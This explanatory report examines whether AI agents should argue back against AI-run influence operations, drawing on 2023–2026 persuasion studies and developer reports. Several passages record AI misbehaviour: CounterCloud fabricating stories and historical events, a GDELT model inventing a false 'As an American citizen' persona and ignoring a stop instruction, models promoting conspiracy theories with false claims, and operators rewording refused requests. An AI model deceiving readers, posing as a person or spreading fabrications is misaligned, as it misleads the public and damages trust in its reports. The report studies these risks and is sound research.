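# Should AI Agents Be Allowed to Argue Back Against Other AI Agents in Public Discourse?

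## What does it mean for one AI to argue back against another?

Automated counter-messaging is the use of software, now mostly large language models, to publish messages that rebut, pre-empt or crowd out an influence operation. An influence operation is an organised effort to shift public opinion that hides who is behind it or that its accounts work together. People who run such operations already use AI to write their posts, and some people who want to stop them propose using AI to respond. One program then posts a claim in public, another posts a reply disputing it, and people read both.

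In a hypothetical exchange on the morning of an election, software writes and posts a claim that polling stations in one city have run out of ballots, using an account with an ordinary name and a generated profile photo. A few minutes later, a civic group's account, labelled as an AI, replies that the stations are open and links to the election office's notice. The first account responds with a photograph of a long queue taken in another year. Four hundred people see the thread, including some city residents who have not voted yet.

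When one AI argues back against another, its reply is for the people who read the exchange without taking part. The account that posted the rumour about the ballots has no opinion to change, and whoever operates it is doing a job and will not give it up over a link to an official notice. In a debate between two people, one side occasionally persuades the other, but here nobody can concede, so the reply matters for its effect on readers. It can win on every point and still do harm, for instance by leaving readers unsure whether to believe anything about the ballots, or by spreading the rumour to people who would never have seen it.

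### Bots, bot fleets and swarms

A bot is an account that uses software to write or send its posts, and a bot fleet is many bots run by one operator for one purpose. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a large fleet in October 2026, with the US midterm elections among its targets. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), more than 50 fake personas posted once each. Over 1,000 other accounts then quote-posted those posts, embedding them in new posts without adding any words, in busy reply threads under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. They did this about 80 times a minute and made an estimated 150,000 quote-posts over three days. An AI arguing back would have had very little to argue with, because nearly all of the activity was repetition.

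A swarm is a more demanding idea: a bot fleet whose AI agents keep lasting identities, coordinate and adapt with little human direction. The usual definition comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, and it has five parts:

1. The agents keep the same identities over time and remember what has happened to them.
2. They pursue common goals together, though no two need sound alike.
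3. They adjust as they go, to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people write back.
4. Humans supervise them very little.
5. They can work on several platforms.

A swarm's ability to adapt matters most for anyone thinking of arguing back. A scripted bot posts the same thing whether or not somebody rebuts it, but a swarm could use the rebuttal to identify which version of the claim is weak and try another. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) lists counter-messaging among the conditions to which such agents would adapt.

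The 2026 paper does not count a large volume of AI-written political text as a swarm, nor a set of fake accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule. It ranks the possibilities in four levels. At the first, people use AI to draft, translate or vary messages. At the second, people direct coordinated synthetic personas with distinct characters. At the third, agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

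### Four forms of answer

"Arguing back" covers several practices that have little in common beyond the software they use. They differ in who asked for the reply, who sees it, and what readers know about its source.

The simplest form is the uninvited public reply, in which a bot finds a false or hateful post and answers underneath it. This is a kind of counterspeech, which means publicly challenging a post instead of removing it. It is usually also debunking, which means correcting a false claim after people have seen it. Schroeder and Cha's group propose a restricted version, in which defensive agents post counter-narratives only where someone has detected and verified manipulation. These posts carry a watermark and an open label naming their source. The label is a form of disclosure, which means telling readers that a message comes from an AI and on whose behalf.

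In a second practice, people either request the software's check or approve it before most readers see it. On X, a reader who doubts a post can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, and ask whether the post is true. The platform also runs Community Notes, where users write corrections that appear only when raters of differing views find them helpful. AI notewriters can draft notes for these human raters to judge.

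An AI can also warn one reader privately. Schroeder and Cha's group sketch an "AI shield" that would mark posts likely to come from a swarm, let the user hide them or rank them lower, and show a short note on their origin. If the scoring happens on the user's own device, nobody else learns what that person reads. A private warning can come after a false claim or before it. Warning people beforehand, about a claim or a manipulation technique, is called prebunking. A private warning adds nothing to the public thread, so it cannot provoke a quarrel there or help other readers. The shield's shared reports are a weakness, because a swarm could use them to vouch for its own propaganda and flag its opponents.

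The last form is a covert fleet, in which many accounts pose as ordinary people and oppose another AI's message. The fleet may argue against the message or only dilute it, which means adding other content to reduce the message's share of attention without answering it. A covert fleet is an influence operation by the definition given above because it hides who is behind it, even if its operator believes that everything it posts is true. Whether such fleets should still be used against other swarms is a separate dispute.

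All four can raise the same policy question for a company that supplies the model. Each becomes a counter-persuasion deployment when someone uses the model to change the minds of people an influence operation has reached or may reach.

### Early demonstrations

Working systems for automated rebuttal appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. The best known is CounterCloud, which an engineer began to build in the spring of 2023. Given the web address of an article to oppose, the program fetched the text and sent it to ChatGPT to write a counter-article, varying the tone and structure so that the results would not look alike. *Hacking Reality* (Banias, 2023), a talk at a hacking conference, highlighted the "gatekeeper", a module that decided which content deserved an answer and passed over items such as football scores. The system also invented journalists, with biographies and photographs,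 and added reader comments under some articles. It drafted Twitter replies to hostile accounts and picked out friendly posts to like or repost.

The engineer soon found that rebuttal alone was not enough to steer the system, which also needed a list of narratives to promote and another to oppose. The test case set Russian state media against the United States, partly because Russian outlets publish so much that there was always something new to counter. After about a month of work by one developer, CounterCloud ran for three days without human intervention. It cost less than $400 a month to run. A second version, built on an open-source model instead of ChatGPT, worked almost as well. This matters for later arguments about model developers' rules because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision.

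CounterCloud never faced an audience, because its site stayed behind a password and its tweets never appeared elsewhere. The engineer judged the output convincing about 90% of the time, but that was one person's impression of their own system. The project showed that the pipeline was cheap, not that it could persuade people. Its methods are more troubling. To answer Russian propaganda, it made up stories and historical events, so one of the first systems built to argue back against disinformation also produced it. Getting it to do so took no special effort.

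The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, tried something similar with an emphasis on diplomacy. Its *Fully Autonomous Diplomacy + Counter-Messaging Experiments With ChatGPT + GDELT* used a news broadcast from Iranian state television that software had transcribed and translated. The experimenter asked ChatGPT whether the segment was negative about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, then asked for a persuasive Facebook post that countered it. The first draft opened "As an American citizen" and addressed other Americans, who were the wrong audience for a rebuttal of Iranian television. The prompt had not requested this false identity, and the experimenter had already called such uses "extremely ethically fraught".

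*More Experiments In Automated Diplomacy*, a later test from the GDELT Project, used several texts instead of one, all on the war in Ukraine. The prompt told the model to decide whether an article showed Ukraine in a negative light and, if so, to write a point-by-point rebuttal for Facebook. In response to a *Washington Post* opinion piece warning that Ukraine risked defeat, with American aid delayed, the model wrote that there might be hurdles but that allies would step up. It offered no facts about the aid. The author found the results "fairly unimaginative and unpersuasive". The model also classified articles unreliably. It judged a BBC report on missile strikes against Kyiv as not negative, then wrote a cheerful post about it, although the instructions told it to stop. It correctly answered "NO" all three times for a favourable article from *Foreign Policy*.

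That test used GPT-3.5, whose flat prose is no guide to what models write in 2026, but the test's design is less dated. GDELT and CounterCloud both selected texts because they were unwelcome, not because they were false or came from an influence operation. An opinion piece in an American newspaper and an analysis from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, went through the same rebuttal routine that the earlier experiment had applied to state television. Any system that argues back needs a rule for picking its opponents, and "negative about our side" is by far the easiest rule to write.

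### What there was to answer in 2026

Two reports from AI developers give the most detailed view of current influence operations, because the developers could see the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. Both companies banned the accounts and rated the operations' reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is activity confined to a single platform, and higher categories indicate wider spread and more public exposure.

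| Operation | What the software did | What people did | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites, run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) | Wrote or rewrote articles in a fixed format, ready to publish; at least 8,913 appeared, in about 20 languages | Chose the countries and the political slant, apparently to suit paying clients | Category Two; little observable engagement |
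| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, from an Istanbul company (Anthropic) | Built voter targeting for all 222 constituencies and dashboards for about 1,000 fake accounts | Picked the targets and reworded requests that Claude refused | Category Two; no sign of spread into real communities |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Produced batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts; a script queued the videos on YouTube | One man set up the pipeline and rotated through 29 Claude accounts | Category Three; no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried it |
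| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Turned talking points into scripts, posts and even staff contracts | Supplied the topics and ran the news desk | Category Four; daily FM broadcasts |
| "Tech and Tariffs" comments and cartoons (OpenAI) | Wrote short comments in bulk and drew cartoons | Set the themes and specified who could appear in the cartoons | Category One; little or no engagement on most posts |

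The Bangladesh operation was the most automated of these, but it was still far from a swarm. It followed a schedule, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the program changed its stories in response to viewers. In the other operations, people ran the organisation and used the software mostly for editing and programming. The same is true of the Chinese "cyber special operations" described in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), which involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models.

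Another case from Anthropic involved something closer to an autonomous agent and took place largely out of public view. People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK used a shared AI agent to read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The agent had long-term memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. A committee still approved material, and human correctors passed it up to managers. A public reply could not have reached the people in those chats, but a private warning might have.

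A campaign can deceive readers about who is speaking while making an argument that many people believe. Alongside "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI found a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon", whose posts argued that AI data centres raise electricity bills for American households and linked to genuine news stories about power auctions. Many Americans sincerely hold that view. The people behind the posts, however, were posing as Americans and probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. An AI that answered with figures about electricity prices would have taken a side in a real domestic argument, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in that side. Telling readers where the accounts came from would have addressed the deception, but it would have risked making local critics of data centres look like foreign agents.

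The French network sometimes rewrote the same source story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so a rebuttal of one version could have supported another version from the same operator. It sold influence to whoever paid. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. That timing exposed the network, which examining any single article would not have done.

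The Malaysian platform is relevant to who should be trusted to argue back, because its makers presented it as a tool for cyber defence and against disinformation. In fact, it ran the fake accounts and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Its makers also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got it. Anyone can promise to fight disinformation, so a buyer or regulator would need to see the actual accounts and messages.

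In these cases, more automated operations rarely reached wider audiences. Among Anthropic's cases, the operations with the widest authentic audiences supplied content to state media, which already had radio and television audiences. Elaborate preparation did not guarantee readers either. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian-origin campaign built around a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index flattering to Russia, but the campaign's audiences appear to have been relatively small.

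On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a history of staging whistleblower videos. Jessica Brandt stresses in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim the next morning, when testers from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked about it. The claim was now also spreading through software that readers use to check rumours.

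The low reach in the developers' reports may understate what these operations could achieve. Anthropic sees an operation while someone is still building it, and it broke up several before they could gather an audience, so their failure is little evidence of how they would have fared if left alone. The reports also cover only people who used the companies' own models. They miss operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, and OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy emphasizes such models.

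### Whether influence operations change opinion

The Breakout Scale measures how far content travels. It doesn't measure whether people believe it, so even for the daily broadcasts in the Central African Republic, we know only that many people could have heard the message.

Researchers looking for evidence on opinion still return to the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election, in which employees of the Internet Research Agency posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined how exposure related to attitudes and voting. It found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This is good evidence against the popular belief that the tweets swayed large numbers of voters, but weaker evidence against small effects or effects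 on the few people who saw most of the material. The study also covers only one platform in one election.

Schroeder and colleagues (2025) cite the study with two reservations. The agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which people can absorb without changing their votes. Its staff were also human, which limited how much they could write and how quickly they could learn from what failed. AI loosens both limits. In one sign of this, a state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility in them. Neither finding shows that the campaign changed public opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review of how AI is changing these campaigns, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise their quantity and quality but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

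Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. None of the cases in the table clearly reaches the third level of their ladder, where agents adapt on their own. However, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik reports a fully autonomous operation on a simulated social platform in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*. An AI campaign manager and a group of AI operators planned a campaign, published and amplified material, measured who encountered it and used those measurements in later decisions. The experiment demonstrates that software can carry out all these steps without a person, but not how real readers would respond.

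This limits where an AI that argues back would be useful. Most of the operations that investigators caught in 2026 had few genuine readers, so a public reply would have helped few people and might have given the claim its first real audience. Replies are most needed for the rare item that spreads widely, but there is little time to prepare them. The Talarico video reached 850,000 viewers within a day, before there was an authoritative rebuttal for an AI to draw on.

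## Can AI-written arguments change people's minds, and does the truth have an advantage?

In experiments, a few minutes of text conversation with a chatbot typically moves people's stated opinions by 2 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and some of the change lasts for weeks. The truth has less of an advantage than one might hope. Models that argued for conspiracy theories shifted belief about as far as models that argued against them, unless training or instructions restricted the model to accurate claims. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to pay attention, and the effects may differ for a bystander scrolling past a reply.

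### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

The best-known election experiments are in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, December 2025). About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen candidate, and gave the rating again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

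The chatbots worked best on people who opposed their candidate. When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. These figures come from Cornell University's account of the work, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the larger shift among Harris voters, but both senior authors work at Cornell, so Cornell's version is more likely to be right. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

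The effects were larger outside the United States. When the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came from about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. A likely explanation is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few had firm views on psychedelics, though this fits the Canadian and Polish results less well.

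A shift of a few points need not change a vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University who wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that the American chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not how they viewed their own. Counter-messaging usually has a narrower aim than changing votes. Someone who rebuts the rumour about missing ballots wants readers to stop believing one claim, which readers can do without changing parties.

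### Why a pile of specific claims persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on what makes these chatbots persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured participants' agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

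The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques well regarded among campaigners, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the bare instruction. Moral reframing presents the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experience.

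The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. When they compared strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their experimental conditions. Similarly, Lin's team found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when told not to use facts.

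Other suspected causes turned out to be weaker. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A public reply, which cannot be tailored to each of the hundreds of people who will read it, may therefore lose little by being generic.

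Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. In one method, a second model scored at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn and picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

An association between claims and persuasion does not prove that the claims cause the persuasion. A later study by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, first released in June 2026, came closer to testing this directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) randomly matched people with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In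 the three on UK policy questions, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, and no group of human persuaders came close to that without help.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour and a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 13 earlier conversations; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
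| 19 professional canvassers | A typical career total of 10,000 conversations; £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two more sessions of practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The researchers then made the AI write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters. Without these limits, it wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With them, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations dropped from about 37 to about 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell less. So most of the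 AI's advantage over expert humans seems to come from how much it writes. It can still persuade at human length, but no better than a well-prepared person.

This matters for counter-messaging because replies in public threads are short. A bot that answers in two or three sentences loses the advantage that let AI beat the debaters, but it is still cheap and can answer thousands of posts at any hour.

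In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the same researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed policy. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had earlier found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. These results suggest that one conversation still has a small effect months later. To change minds lastingly, both the people running an influence operation and their opponents would have to keep talking to people.

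### More persuasive settings, less accurate claims

People respond to the number of claims, so a persuader can gain by adding more of them, true or not. Hackenburg and Tappin's team used a web-searching model to check 466,769 claims from all their experiments, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

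The researchers also estimated the effect of combining every setting that made a chatbot more persuasive. The resulting chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the team told one large model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both December 2025 papers, explained the pattern to Science News: a model that needs a million facts will "eventually" run out of good ones and start using worse ones. On this account, inaccuracy comes from demanding too many facts, so a counter-messaging bot that needs only the election office's notice to make its case would avoid the problem.

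Readers are bad at noticing when a persuader's claims are false. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

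Errors may also fall unevenly between political sides. In Lin's experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries, although all had the same instruction to be truthful. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. An organization rebutting false claims about candidates of every party therefore could not assume that one model with one set of instructions would be equally reliable for each.

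### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Research on AI debunking began to attract wide attention in 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that people who believed conspiracy theories had never heard evidence that addressed their own reasons. Many psychologists thought instead that the theories met an emotional need, so evidence would not change believers' minds. The researchers asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them, and then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three exchanges.

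Walsh reports in *MIT study* that the conversation took about eight minutes and reduced belief in the theory by 20% on average. A quarter of participants went from believing it to being unsure. The effect lasted at least two months. In a follow-up, an AI that presented evidence without friendly chat still reduced belief, while one that tried to persuade without evidence did not.

Old conspiracy theories are in one respect easier to rebut, because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. Most influence operations spread new claims. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case of new conspiracy theories twice, each time within days of an event. They recruited 472 people after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 people after the assassination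 of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Everyone in both groups held some conspiratorial belief about what had happened.

The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. After the attack on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the model relied less on facts and logic than it does with old theories. Instead, it more often pointed out how little anyone knew yet, asked people what would count as evidence, and directed them to credible sources. That is encouraging for cases like the Talarico video, because it means an AI can argue for patience even when it can't yet argue for an answer. However, the conversations about the attack on Trump did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there hardly was one.

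It is uncertain whether a debunking conversation makes people more sceptical of the next rumour. After a second gunman was caught near Trump two months later, people who had had the conversation were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. After a shooting at a church in Michigan, participants from the Kirk experiment showed no such difference in their beliefs about that attack, though those who had had the conversation scored about 3 points lower on a measure of general conspiracy beliefs.

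### When the model argues for the conspiracy

These debunking experiments don't show that truth helps, because in all of them the AI argued for the position the evidence supported. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI that argued for conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the chosen theories as false.

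| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
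| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the difference between arguing for and against is too small to separate from chance, so honest argument did not beat dishonest argument on average. Participants in those experiments also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. One reason may be that people had picked theories they found half plausible, so they found it more pleasant to talk to a model that agreed with them. But honest argument produced large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

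Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for the theory by roughly two-thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against it. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of conversations the model did not carry out its assignment, and often argued against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts. Even when it followed the assignment, it was less persuasive. This limits the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, because when the evidence lies mostly on one side, a bot arguing that side can stick to accurate claims while losing almost no persuasive effect.

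Accurate claims can still mislead. The constrained model raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker checking each sentence would have found little to object to. A rebuttal can also leave readers with a false impression even when every sentence in it is correct.

The last experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. When the researchers told it to promote one, it argued against the theory instead in 62.5% of the conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false. The other three companies' models complied at least 88% of the time. So whatever advantage the truth has here depends on choices by the model's developer or the person who writes its instructions. Someone who wants to spread a false story can choose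 a model that complies, or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

After each conversation in which the model had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them and then talked to a second AI that rebutted its specific false claims. This more than undid the harm. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. We should not expect the same result in a public thread. In the study, the correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and everyone who had heard the false claims heard the rebuttal. An influence operation doesn't admit its deception, and many people who see its posts will never see a rebuttal.

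In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said each time how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect on sharing. With Claude and Grok, for example, willingness to post in favour rose by only about 9 points, even though belief had risen by more than 20. People may be more careful with a doubtful claim when their name is attached to it.

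That is the best evidence here that the truth has an advantage, and it concerns the stage at which rumours spread. But nobody in the study actually posted anything, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people post conspiracy theories. People running an influence operation with a thousand fake accounts also don't need to worry about their reputation, so they can share the rumours themselves.

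### Warning voters before they meet the rumour

Prebunking can reach people before a false claim does, provided someone can predict the claim. Election rumours are fairly predictable because the same ones return every cycle. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested warnings written by GPT-4o on 5,432 registered US voters in the days before the 2024 election. Some participants read or discussed a warning about rumours either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that the voter rolls were full of dead people. Others received neutral material on topics such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

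The articles raised belief in the rumours by about 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale among people who had received no warning, while belief fell by about 0.13 points among those who had. The difference of 0.32 points was still 0.20 when 4,385 of the participants answered again after the election. The warnings also lowered belief by nearly half a point in the kind of rumour they had not mentioned. Confidence in the national vote count rose a little at first. After the result, that gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, mostly because Republicans, whose candidate had won, became much more confident regardless of what they had read.

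On a 100-point scale, the effect on the targeted rumour would be about 3 points at first and 2 after the election. This is small compared with the effects in the conspiracy experiments, but the test was arguably closer to real conditions. The voters were in the middle of a heated campaign, they had just read the rumours in the words of people who believed them, and the analysis included those who had hardly engaged with the warning. Effects were stronger among participants who had engaged with it.

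Some participants received the warning as an article, and others received the same content from a chatbot. Both reduced belief in the rumours by about the same amount, though only 624 people got the article, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, an election office could publish an article immediately, without having to supervise thousands of conversations.

### From a paid conversation to a passing reply

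An AI that argues in public usually gets only one message in front of a reader, so it matters how persuasive a message is without a conversation. Hackenburg and Tappin's team also had people read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message, a gain of about 3 to 3.6 points, which implies that the message alone moved people by roughly 7 points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* also concerns one-way messages.

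In some experiments, chatbots did not clearly persuade people more than other methods did. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested ways to move Americans towards the middle on immigration. A chatbot, a human with a cash incentive and a plain list of the same arguments each reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds in a survey of 5,267 people, and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

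The studies of breaking news suggest the opposite. Costello and Rabb's team gave some participants a list of the known facts about the attack instead of the debunking conversation. The conversation beat the list by about 6 points in each experiment, and the list did only about 1 point better than an irrelevant chat. A list of facts makes no argument, and when few facts are available, it gives someone who already suspects a cover-up little reason to reconsider. A reply that only links to an official statement is closer to this list than to a 200-word argument. It may be enough for a reader who wonders whether the polling stations are open, but it may be nearly useless for one who thinks the election office is lying.

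Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and had a reason to read the material, and Walter checked that they had read it. A bystander has no such reason and may read half of the reply or none. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a typical conversation in their study lasted 14 minutes and that such attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. They add that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. A bot is well placed to reach many people, since it can reply to every copy of a false post, but so is the operation it opposes.

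The mix of readers is different too. The conspiracy researchers chose people who believed a theory or were unsure of it. Many readers of a real post will already think the claim is false, so a reply can't reduce their belief much. The average effect across everyone who sees the thread should therefore be smaller than the averages above, even if the reply works just as well on readers who believe the claim or are unsure of it.

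Readers in public also have more grounds for suspicion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to persuade people of the consensus view among economists when they thought it was politically biased. Participants in most of the other experiments had no particular reason to suspect the model of bias, but on a public platform, opponents would quickly give readers one. The evidence so far suggests that labelling a reply as coming from an AI does not have a similar effect.

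Changed opinions do not always lead to changed behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions (2026)* measured real petition signatures and donations among 14,779 UK adults. AI conversations could produce both, but their effects on attitudes did not necessarily match their effects on actions, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. The right content may depend on the action. In the contest with human experts, an AI that explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve raised over three times as much as professional fundraisers, though a few months later neither had a detectable effect on new donations. For the voter who read that the polling stations had run out of ballots, the outcome that matters is whether they vote, and a small drop in belief on a survey scale is only indirect evidence of that.

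## What happens to a reader when both sides have an AI?

People who read two AIs arguing over a factual question tend to judge it more accurately afterwards, by 7 to 16 percentage points in two recent studies. Reading a single AI that may argue either side does not help them on average. But no published experiment seems to have shown people AI arguments from both sides of a political question and compared them with people who saw one side or neither. There are therefore few direct tests of what happens when an AI answers an influence operation, and most of the evidence comes from related research.

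### Cancelling out, learning or giving up

A voter who reads that the polling stations have run out of ballots, and then reads a reply disputing it, could respond in one of three ways. The voter may go back to what they believed before reading either message. They may learn from the exchange that the stations are open and why. Or they may decide that nobody can tell what is true and stop trying to judge.

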